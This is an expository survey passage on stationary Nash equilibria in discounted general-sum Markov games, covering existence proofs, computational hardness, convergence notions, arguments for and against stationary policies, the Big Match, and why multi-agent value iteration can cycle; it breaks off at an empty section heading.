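# Learning stationary Nash equilibrium policies in infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games

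## Markov games and stationary Nash equilibria

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that changes in response to them. At every step the environment is in one of finitely many states. Each player sees the state, picks an action and receives a reward. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. If there is only one state, the players repeat the same ordinary game, defined by a table of payoffs.

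The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own. The simplest equilibria are stationary, meaning that each player's choice depends only on the current state. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game with discounted rewards has a stationary equilibrium. The result covers general-sum games, where the players' rewards may conflict fully, partly or not at all. No known efficient method finds such an equilibrium in every game, and the problem is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no such method exists.

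### The model

A finite discounted Markov game has a finite set of states $S$, players $1,\dots,m$, and a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each player. When the players choose the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ in state $s$, player $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,a)$, a number in $[0,1]$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The first state comes from an initial distribution $\mu$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of rewards at each later step. If the players follow the policies $\pi$, the value of the game to player $i$ from state $s$ is

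$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and $V_i^{\pi}(\mu)$ is the average of $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ when $\mu$ selects $s$.

The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average, and every value lies in $[0,1]$. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) uses the same convention. Many other papers omit the factor, which matters when comparing theorems because an error of $\varepsilon$ in their units is an error of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ here.

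The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be treated as the length of the game, because discounting is equivalent to ending play with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, which gives an average of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, cut play off after $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, since later steps have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$.

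We will use the following example several times. Two boats share a fishery. At each step while the stock is healthy, each boat fishes either hard, for a reward of 1, or gently, for a reward of 1/2. The stock then collapses with probability 0 if both boats fished gently, 1/2 if one fished hard, and 1 if both did. Collapse is permanent, and both boats receive a reward of 0 from then on. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8. If a boat expects a reward of $r$ per step while the stock is healthy, and the stock collapses with probability $p$ per step, then the boat's value satisfies $V=0.2\,r+0.8\,(1-p)V$, so $V=r/(1+4p)$.

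The policy probabilities enter $p$, and $p$ sits in the denominator. The same thing happens in general. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, write the value in matrix form; with the normalisation used here it is

$$V_i^{\pi}=(1-\gamma)\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,r_i^{\pi},$$

where $P^{\pi}$ holds the state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$ and $r_i^{\pi}$ the expected reward in each state. The inverse makes a player's value a ratio of polynomials in its own policy, whereas in a one-shot game the payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities. A good deal of the trouble with these games starts there.

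### Policies

A history-dependent policy may use all states and actions so far. A nonstationary Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ whenever the game is in state $s$, and a table of $|S|\times|A_i|$ numbers describes the policy completely. Stationary policies are adequate because the horizon is infinite. Kalogiannis and Panageas point out that if play has a known last step, a stationary policy can fail to be optimal even when there is only one player.

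Nash equilibria are by definition product policies, meaning that each player randomises independently and the probability of a joint action is the product $\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\cdots\pi_m(a_m\mid s)$. Under a correlated policy, a shared random signal recommends a joint action, and the recommendations to different players may depend on one another.

The timing of randomisation also matters. A stationary policy randomises afresh at every visit to a state. A player could instead draw a plan once, before play begins, from the $|A_i|^{|S|}$ plans that assign one action to each state. Suppose one boat always fishes hard. If the other boat tosses a fair coin at every step, the first boat's value is 1/4. If the other boat tosses the coin once and sticks with the result, the first boat's value is the average of 1/3 and 1/5, or about 0.267.

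### One player against fixed opponents

Suppose every player except $i$ commits to a stationary policy, and write $\pi_{-i}$ for those policies together. Player $i$ can then average over the others' dice:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These new transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the state and player $i$'s action, so they define an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policies are exactly player $i$'s best responses.

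Suppose the other boat in the fishery fishes hard with probability $q$. Fishing hard gives a reward of 1 and a collapse probability of $(1+q)/2$, so its value is $1/(3+2q)$. Fishing gently gives a reward of 1/2 and a collapse probability of $q/2$, so its value is $1/(2+4q)$. Gentle fishing is better when $q$ is below 1/2, hard fishing is better when $q$ is above 1/2, and the two are equal at 1/2. The game therefore has three stationary equilibria: both boats fish gently and get 1/2 each, both fish hard and get 1/5 each, or each tosses its own fair coin at every step and gets 1/4.

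Every finite discounted Markov decision process has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from all states at once, so player $i$ always has a best response of this form to stationary opponents. Remembering the past would not help player $i$, because the opponents react only to the current state, and once that state is known, earlier play carries no information about what comes next. A stationary equilibrium therefore withstands every deviation, including those that condition on the whole history, although it is defined using only stationary ones. The argument requires opponents without memory. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if the opponents have memory, player $i$ still faces a decision process, but its state includes that memory, and the process is only partially observable if the memory is hidden.

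The reduction also makes equilibria easy to check, though they remain hard to find. Given a known game and a candidate policy for each player, one can solve $m$ separate decision processes in polynomial time and compare the optimal values with those the candidate policies achieve.

### Equilibrium conditions

Write $\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}$ for the situation in which player $i$ switches to $\pi_i'$, randomising independently, while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. The largest gain that any player could make by switching is

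$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mu}(\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{\pi_i'}\Big[V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\Big].$$

A stationary product policy π is an **ε-Nash equilibrium** from μ if $\mathrm{Gap}_{\mu}(\pi)\le\varepsilon$, and an exact Nash equilibrium if the gap is zero. An algorithm that outputs rational probabilities cannot always return an exact equilibrium. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games with rational rewards and transition probabilities in which the only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

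The equilibrium is **perfect** if the condition holds from every starting state separately:

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every player } i,\text{ state } s \text{ and policy } \pi_i'.$$

Economists know this as a Markov perfect equilibrium. The weaker condition can rule out very little. If μ starts the fishery in its collapsed state, every policy is an exact equilibrium from μ, because neither boat can ever fish. Suppose instead that the stock is healthy and one boat fishes hard while the other fishes gently. The hard-fishing boat gets 1/3 but could get 1/2 by changing its policy, a gain of 1/6, and the other boat could gain 1/30. If μ puts only 6 per cent of its weight on the healthy state, the gap is 6 per cent of 1/6, or 0.01, so the pair of policies counts as a 0.01-equilibrium.

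When μ gives every state positive weight, an exact equilibrium from μ is also perfect. A best response is optimal from all states at once, so a gain at one state cannot cancel against a loss at another. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium from μ, the gain at $s$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$. Such an equilibrium is perfect up to an error of $\varepsilon/\min_s \mu(s)$, which can be large if μ gives some state very little weight.

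Dropping the requirement of independent dice gives the **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE). Here π is a joint policy that may correlate the players' actions, and $\pi_{-i}$ is what remains of it when one ignores player $i$'s part. The inequalities stay the same:

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and policy } \pi_i',$$

with a perfect version that replaces μ by every state $s$. The deviating player walks away from the signal before seeing any recommendation.

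In a one-state game, two drivers meet at a crossing. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 1 and the second gets 1/2. If both wait, each gets 1/4, and if both go, each gets 0. A fair signal that sends one driver at a time gives each an average of 3/4. A driver who ignores the signal averages 1/2 by always going and 3/8 by always waiting, so obeying it is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). If the drivers instead each toss a fair coin independently, they average 7/16. Either could average 1/2 by always going, so these policies are not a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but turning a CCE into a Nash equilibrium requires special structure in the game.

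Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, caution about the word "stationary". In a stationary Markov CCE, the correlation device draws a new joint action at each visit to a state. If a common seed instead selects a whole profile of stationary policies at the start, the result can also satisfy the CCE inequalities, but the seed correlates actions across states and visits, so a table of joint action probabilities for each state cannot describe it.

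### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

Nash's theorem for finite one-shot games does not directly prove that a stationary Nash equilibrium exists, because history-dependent policies form an infinite-dimensional space. The theorem does apply if each player is restricted to its finitely many deterministic stationary plans. In the resulting equilibrium, however, players may choose a whole plan at random at the start, which differs from following a stationary policy, as in the fishery example.

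Fink's proof works with the stationary policies directly. Fink writes it for costs that players minimise; for rewards it runs as follows. Fix a profile $x$ of stationary policies, and let $v$ be any guess at each player's value in each state. Improve the guess by letting each player optimise one step ahead while the others follow $x$:

$$(T_x v)_i(s)=\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim x_{-i}(s)}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

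Applying $T_x$ to two different guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma < 1$. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to a single fixed point $\beta(x)$, which gives each player's best-response value against $x$.

Next, let $\varphi(x)$ be the set of all profiles in which every player, at every state, uses only actions that attain the maximum when the future is worth $\beta(x)$. This set is never empty, and it is closed and convex because the one-step objective is linear in a player's action probabilities and a mixture of optimal actions is optimal. Fink then shows that $\varphi$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $x_n\to x$, $y_n\to y$, and each $y_n$ belongs to $\varphi(x_n)$, then $y$ belongs to $\varphi(x)$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to such maps and yields a profile $x$ that belongs to $\varphi(x)$. In that profile each player plays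 optimally against the others at every state, so its actual value equals its best-response value and the profile is a perfect equilibrium.

Takahashi describes his argument as closely related to Fink's, but he assumes a positive chance that play stops at each step, where Fink assumes discounting. He also allows infinitely many actions, provided the action sets are compact and the rewards are continuous. He looks for values and policies together as a single fixed point, using Fan and Glicksberg's generalisation of Kakutani's theorem.

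Fink's proof shows how to compute best-response values, but not how to find an equilibrium. The inner iteration computes these values with an error that shrinks geometrically. The outer step, which replaces $x$ with a member of $\varphi(x)$, is not a contraction, so repeating it need not converge. In the fishery, if boat 1 starts by fishing hard and boat 2 gently, and both switch to their best responses at the same time, then boat 1 fishes gently and boat 2 hard. The next round returns them to where they started, so they cycle forever.

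Later proofs replaced the set-valued map with an ordinary function, without removing this difficulty. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, raise the probability of every action that would do better than the current policy, in proportion to the improvement, and rescale:

$$f(\pi)_i(s,a_i)=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+g_i(s,a_i)}{1+\sum_{b}g_i(s,b)}.$$

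Here $g_i(s,a_i)$ is the gain in value from always taking $a_i$ at $s$, or zero if there is no gain. The fixed points of $f$ are the perfect equilibria, and $f$ is continuous, so at least one exists by Brouwer's theorem. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a function that takes a step along each player's own value gradient and then projects back onto the set of policies. Both functions are easy to evaluate. But Brouwer's theorem does not locate the fixed point, iterating the function need not converge to it, and searching a fine grid of policies requires a number of points exponential in the number of states.

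### Computing, learning and converging

Three different tasks go by the name of "finding" an equilibrium, and a positive result for one may mean little for another.

In the computation problem, a single algorithm receives the full tables of rewards and transition probabilities and computes every player's policy. Its efficiency is measured by running time.

In the learning problem, the algorithm cannot see the tables and must learn from samples. Some theorems assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and joint action. Others allow only trajectories, where the players choose policies, play from μ, and record what happens. Daskalakis and colleagues use trajectories, and their players initially know only the number of states, the discount factor and their own action sets. Efficiency now also depends on the number of samples. Anyone who has the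 tables can generate samples from them, so an efficient learning algorithm is also an efficient computation algorithm, and hardness of computation implies hardness of learning. However, an equilibrium that is easy to compute may still be hard to learn. Daskalakis and colleagues observe that perfect nonstationary CCEs are easy to compute but impossible to learn from trajectories, because a perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every state, including those that play from μ never reaches and so provides no data about.

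In the third task, each player runs its own update rule on what it observes, without a central program, and the question is whether play settles at an equilibrium. In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) distinguish such dynamics from methods that require players to coordinate or to solve computationally demanding subproblems. They regard those methods as ways to compute an equilibrium, not as behaviour one would expect from self-interested agents. Depending on the setting, a player may know the model and see its opponents' actions, see the actions without knowing the model, or see only states and its own rewards, perhaps without knowing that it has opponents.

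Garrido-Merchán objects to using the reduction to a decision process to justify having every player run a single-agent algorithm, because the reduction holds only when opponents stay fixed. In simultaneous learning, each player's transition probabilities and rewards change as the others update. A more basic obstacle is that uncoupled dynamics, in which no player's rule uses the other players' payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in general games, as Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) cites this result as its starting point. According to *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026), the existing positive results for general-sum Markov games typically rely on coordination between players or on processing after play has ended.

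Let $\pi^1,\pi^2,\dots,\pi^T$ be the policies that a procedure produces, and let $\bar\pi^T$ be the policy that averages each player's action probabilities in each state over all $T$ policies. Convergence guarantees bound one of four quantities.

| Kind of convergence | Quantity that must go to zero |
|---|---|
| Last-iterate | $\mathrm{Gap}_\mu(\pi^T)$ |
| Random-iterate | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Gap}_\mu(\pi^t)$ |
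| Best-iterate | $\min_{t\le T}\mathrm{Gap}_\mu(\pi^t)$ |
| Average | $\mathrm{Gap}_\mu(\bar\pi^T)$ |

The first three senses of convergence are ordered from strongest to weakest. The average is different because it may be a policy that nobody ever played. With the cycling boats, the gap from a healthy stock is 1/6 at every step, so the play converges in none of the first three senses. But after any even number of steps, the average policy is the fair coin for both boats, which is an exact equilibrium. This is luck, since nothing ensures that an average of policies is near an equilibrium in a general-sum Markov game. In two-player zero-sum one-shot games, by contrast, averaging the play of suitable learning rules provably works.

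Best-iterate, random-iterate and last-iterate guarantees can differ even for the same algorithm. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a widely used rule, on zero-sum games with two actions per player and an equilibrium in which both players mix. Its best iterate has a gap of order $T^{-1/6}$ or better in all such games. The random-iterate gap has no uniform bound better than order $1/\log T$, and the last iterate has no uniform rate. Best-iterate guarantees are useful mainly for computation, where a program can measure each policy's gap and keep the policy with the smallest. A player who cannot see the others' policies cannot tell which iterate was best.

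### The open problem

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) states the established facts that stationary Nash equilibria always exist and that computing or even approximating one is intractable in general Markov games. The remaining task is to find which games are exceptions to this intractability.

"Efficient" here means polynomial in the game's size, in $1/\varepsilon$ and in $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is fairly lenient in $\varepsilon$, because each further decimal digit of accuracy may multiply the work by a constant. Deng and colleagues pose a more demanding problem, in which the required error can be exponentially small. The game's size is ambiguous when there are many players, because the reward and transition tables have an entry for every joint action, and the number of joint actions is the product $|A_1|\cdots|A_m|$, which is exponential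 in $m$. An algorithm that must read the tables cannot avoid this exponential dependence, but a learning algorithm might, and the bounds in the stronger results depend on the sum $|A_1|+\cdots+|A_m|$ instead of the product.

The problem is to determine which classes of Markov games have an algorithm that, for every game in the class and every $\varepsilon>0$, outputs a stationary product policy $\pi$ with $\mathrm{Gap}_{\mu}(\pi)\le\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the game, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the game is unknown, the number of samples the algorithm uses must also be polynomial in these quantities.

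## Why stationary policies are preferred, and what they give up

The open problem requires a stationary policy, although players in a Markov game could also base their actions on the step count or on what the others did earlier. As explained above, no player can gain by deviating from a stationary equilibrium, even to a nonstationary policy. But requiring stationarity rules out equilibria that depend on the step count or past play, and some of those are better for every player.

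### Size

A general time-dependent policy takes infinite space to write down, since it has a separate table for every step. Daskalakis and colleagues get round this by specifying the policy for the first $H$ steps and letting the players do something arbitrary afterwards, such as choosing actions uniformly at random. The steps after $H$ have a total weight of

$$\gamma^{H}\le e^{-(1-\gamma)H},$$

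which explains the cut-off of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps given earlier. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is $4.605/0.01$, or about 461 steps. A player with 1,000 states and 5 actions would store 5,000 probabilities for a stationary policy and about 2.3 million for a time-dependent one.

Size is a weak argument against using a clock, since a computer can easily hold 2.3 million numbers, but it is a much better argument against remembering past steps. A policy that reacts to the last $K$ steps needs an entry for every possible sequence of $K$ states and joint actions. With 10 states and 4 joint actions, there are already more than 100 million five-step sequences.

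Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, consider stationary strategies attractive because they are succinct and because a single player loses nothing by using them. With several players, the second reason shows only that each has a stationary best response to stationary opponents, and the resulting equilibria may still be poor. Stationary equilibria, though succinct, can also be harder to compute. In turn-based games, where one player acts in each state, Jin and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute, while time-dependent ones take polynomial time if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is not too large.

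### Clocks

At step $t$ the remaining rewards have weights $\gamma^t,\gamma^{t+1},\dots$, and dividing them all by $\gamma^t$ gives back the original weights. A player's preferences about the future are therefore the same at every visit to a state. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) contrasts this with games of fixed length, where the balance between present and future reward shifts as the end approaches.

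So a player facing stationary opponents gains nothing by making its actions depend on the time step. But even when the rewards and transitions don't change over time, a game can have equilibria in which the policies do. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing now meet at every step, with the same rewards as before and $\gamma=0.99$. There are three stationary equilibria. In two of them, the same driver always goes first. In the third, each driver goes with probability 3/5 and gets only 2/5. If the drivers share a clock, they can take turns, and each gets about 3/4. This is also an equilibrium, because neither driver can gain by deviating at any single step and no later action depends on what happens now.

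Taking turns works only if the drivers' clocks agree. If one clock is off by one step, both drivers go at one step and both wait at the next, and each gets about 1/8. Stationary policies don't depend on the time step, so they cannot fail this way, though the drivers would still have to coordinate on one of the three stationary equilibria.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually train a policy that takes the current state as input, which makes it stationary by design. In *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains*, Etesami (2022) adds that general policies often require a lot of computation and that practical applications need policies that are easy to implement. In his model, which he applies to energy management in smart grids, players cannot observe each other's states or actions, so they cannot use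 a policy that responds directly to an opponent's past actions.

When players can see past actions, however, the designer can choose how much of the history to include in the state. Zhu and Lin (2025) study policies that use the last $K$ steps in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*. Recurrent neural networks and Transformers can implement these policies. If a player's opponents use them, the player has a best response with the same length of memory, because the last $K$ steps become part of the state. Zhu and Lin also prove that an equilibrium in $K$-step policies exists for every $K$. The standard methods therefore still apply, but the state space grows exponentially in $K$.

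Zhu and Lin consider it too strong to assume that all opponents are stationary when a player knows little about them. Suppose a player meets an opponent drawn at random from several known types, each with a fixed length of memory. The player's best response may need more memory than any of the types has, because everything the opponent has done so far is evidence of its type. This best response is also hard to compute.

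### Markov perfect equilibrium

Economists reached the same restriction differently. Many economic models don't come with a list of states, and modellers used to decide case by case what the state should include. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, derive the states from the game itself. They group two histories together if each player would rank its options for the rest of the game the same way after either one, provided the other players also treat the two alike. The coarsest grouping with this property retains exactly the payoff-relevant facts. A Markov strategy depends only on which group the history belongs to, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies that form an equilibrium after every history.

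Part of the case for stationary policies is practical. Restricting attention to them removes many equilibria, which makes a model's predictions sharper, and it lets researchers isolate the effect of a state variable such as a firm's capacity. Econometric models also have fewer parameters to estimate, and simulation is easier. More than one equilibrium can still remain, as in the fishery, which has three.

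Maskin and Tirole also defend Markov strategies on principle. These strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, because no player attends to a variable merely because others do. Players behave the same way in two situations that offer the same options and payoffs, whatever happened earlier, and minor causes have minor effects. Maskin and Tirole raise an objection to this last principle themselves. If the payoffs change slightly, so that every past action has a tiny effect on later rewards, then everything becomes payoff-relevant and the restriction to Markov strategies no longer excludes anything. They respond by selecting the equilibria of the changed game that lie close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original, and they prove that such equilibria generically exist.

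Ariel Rubinstein objected that stationarity makes behaviour simple but also keeps beliefs from responding to past play. Suppose a bargainer whose strategy is to demand half the surplus has instead demanded 60 per cent seventeen times in a row. Under a stationary equilibrium, the other side still expects a demand for half next time. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. The appropriate Markov concept for such a game lets beliefs change with experience. This defends the definition, but it implies that the basic version is a poor model of players who are still learning about each other.

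Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, say the principled reasons for the restriction are limited, and offer another. In their leading example, a long-lived firm faces a new potential entrant each period, and each entrant sees only what happened in the period before. In some equilibria, entrants stay out unless the firm accommodated the last one, but they are indifferent between entering and staying out and use the past only to break the tie. If everyone's payoffs are subject to small, random, private changes, ties almost never occur, so an entrant will consider the last period only if it affects how the firm will respond. The firm has no reason to act on that period, because the next entrant will not see it, so only Markov behaviour remains in equilibrium.

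Their theorem covers games in which one player moves at a time and all players, except possibly one, have bounded memory. It does not extend to simultaneous moves, where two players can each respond to a past event because the other does. General Markov games allow simultaneous moves, so the theorem does not justify using stationary policies in them.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much players can lose by ignoring the past. It is a Markov game with a single state, and each player receives the following reward at every step.

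| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

If the other player cooperates with probability $q$ at every step, whatever has happened before, defecting earns $q+0.2(1-q)$ per step and cooperating earns $0.6q$. Defecting is better for every $q$, and it has no later consequences because the other player does not react. Mutual defection is therefore the only stationary equilibrium at any discount factor, and each player gets 0.2 per step. A clock, which helped the drivers, does not help here because an opponent who reacts only to the step number still does not react to a defection.

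Memory does help. Let both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps to this gets 0.6. A player who defects now gets 1 at this step, which has weight $1-\gamma$, and at most 0.2 per step afterwards, which has weight $\gamma$. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

$$0.6\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\cdot 1+\gamma\cdot 0.2\;=\;1-0.8\gamma,$$

that is, if $\gamma\ge 1/2$. Waiting before defecting only postpones the same comparison. The threat is credible because defecting forever is itself an equilibrium. At $\gamma=0.9$ a defector gets 0.28 instead of 0.6, so the incentive to cooperate is strong, and each player gets three times what the stationary equilibrium offers.

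One step of memory is enough to sustain cooperation. The players can cooperate at the start and whenever both cooperated at the previous step, and defect otherwise. If the designer adds the last joint action to the state, this becomes a stationary policy of the enlarged game. Zhu and Lin's example is tit-for-tat, in which each player repeats the other's last action. With the rewards above, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if $\gamma\ge 2/3$. For smaller $\gamma$, a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, which gives $1/(1+\gamma)$.

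The players' gains may harm others. In a pricing game in the textbook chapter *Supergames*, two firms each earn 15 per period while prices are high, a firm that undercuts its rival earns 25, and each firm earns 5 in a price war. The same trigger strategy keeps prices high whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, so a regulator might prefer that the firms use policies that ignore past play.

### Finite horizons

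A stationary policy can fail when play has a known last step, as the fishery shows. Suppose that the season lasts three steps without discounting and that the other boat always fishes gently. Fishing hard earns 1 and destroys the stock with probability 1/2, while fishing gently earns 1/2 and is safe. At the last step, the boat should fish hard. With two steps left, both actions give an expected total of 1.5. With three left, fishing gently gives $0.5+1.5=2$ and fishing hard gives $1+0.75=1.75$. The boat should therefore start gently and end hard, for an expected total of 2. The best stationary policy fishes hard with a probability of about 0.8 and earns only 1.76.

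The remedy is to include the number of remaining steps in the state, or equivalently to use a nonstationary policy.

### Average reward and the Big Match

In some problems, players maximise their long-run average reward, so the present matters no more than the distant future. A single player in a finite decision process of this kind still has an optimal stationary policy, but with two players, stationary policies can be worthless.

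The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Player 2 wants player 1 to earn as little as possible. The first time player 1 predicts 1, player 1 receives that step's reward again at every later step, whatever either player does.

With discounting, a stationary policy works well. Let player 1 predict 1 with probability $x$ at each step. The value $v$ to player 1 satisfies the first equation below if player 2 always picks 0, and the second if player 2 always picks 1:

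$$v=(1-x)\big[(1-\gamma)+\gamma v\big],\qquad v=x+(1-x)\gamma v.$$

The two values are equal when $x=(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, and both are then 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, so this policy is optimal. But the optimal $x$ depends heavily on the discount factor. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 0.0099. If the true discount factor is 0.9999, a policy with that $x$ guarantees only about 0.01, because player 2 can keep picking 0 until player 1 makes the fatal prediction, usually within a few hundred steps.

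Under the average-reward criterion, no $x$ guarantees player 1 more than 0. If $x$ is positive, player 2 can always pick 0. Player 1 eventually predicts 1 and is wrong, and the average tends to 0. If $x$ is zero, player 2 can always pick 1, and player 1 is wrong at every step. Yet against any stationary policy of player 2, player 1 can average at least 1/2 by always predicting the more likely number. So in every pair of stationary policies, one player can gain at least 1/4 by switching. The existence theorem of Fink and Takahashi therefore does not extend to this criterion, and there is not even a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

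Letting player 1's policy depend on the time step does not help either. Suppose player 1 fixes in advance, for each step, the probability of first predicting 1 at that step. Player 2 can find a step after which player 1 is very unlikely to predict 1 for the first time, pick 0 through that step, and pick 1 from then on. Player 1 then almost always either freezes the game with a wrong prediction or keeps predicting 0 while player 2 picks 1.

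Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as desired by tallying how often player 2 has picked each number, and predicting 1 more readily when player 2 has been picking it more often. The number of values this tally can take grows in proportion to the number of steps. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman later proved in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* that a clock and two memory states are enough if player 1 updates the memory at random and keeps it hidden. Hansen and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the opponent can see the memory, no finite number of states guarantees anything above 0, but a number growing like $\log n$ over $n$ steps is enough in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

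Stationary policies are still adequate for some average-reward games, including zero-sum games in which the players take turns. Research on learning also tends to use them. For example, *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) considers only stationary policies, citing a practical preference for simple ones. Etesami's game also has average rewards, but he assumes that each player's state process is ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started. This assumption rules out frozen states like those in the Big Match, where one wrong prediction permanently determines the average reward.

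## Why value iteration and Q-learning fail in general-sum games

Value iteration reliably solves a decision process with one player. It keeps an estimate of each state's value, uses those estimates to compute the value of each action, and replaces each state's estimate with the value of its best action. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers extended the method to general-sum Markov games by replacing the best action with an equilibrium. The extended method can cycle forever, even in a game with only two players and two states.

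### Value iteration with several players

Start with any estimates $V_i(s)$, one for each player and state. In each round, compute the action values

$$Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s').$$

For a fixed state $s$, these numbers are the payoffs of a game, called the stage game, in which the players act once and then collect the estimated value of the state they reach. Value iteration finds a Nash equilibrium $\sigma(s)$ of each stage game, replaces $V_i(s)$ with player $i$'s equilibrium payoff, and repeats. As in most of this literature, values here are discounted sums without the factor $1-\gamma$.

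The method succeeds if its estimates converge, because when the estimates from two successive rounds differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the last $\sigma$ is a stationary equilibrium up to an error of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Value iteration and Q-learning always converge when there is only one player, because their update is a contraction, like the inner iteration in Fink's proof. This follows because the maximum of a list cannot change by more than the largest change in its entries. The same argument works in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria of a stage game have the same payoffs.

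In a general-sum stage game, different equilibria can have different payoffs. The two drivers at the crossing have three equilibria, with payoffs $(1,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,1)$ and $(\tfrac25,\tfrac25)$. Suppose the algorithm always selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The first two tie, so adding 0.001 to driver 1's payoff in either outcome breaks the tie in favour of that outcome. Two payoff tables that differ by 0.001 can therefore give driver 1 payoffs that differ by 1/2, so the update is not a contraction.

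Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the equilibrium chosen in one state determines that state's value, which changes the stage games of all the states that lead to it. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states, so players cannot learn first and agree on an equilibrium afterwards. Equilibrium selection is still a research problem in 2026. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, for example, starts from the observation that a game's equilibria often differ greatly in total welfare.

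The method also fails in a game whose stage games almost always have a single equilibrium, so a better rule for selecting equilibria would not be enough.

### A game with two states

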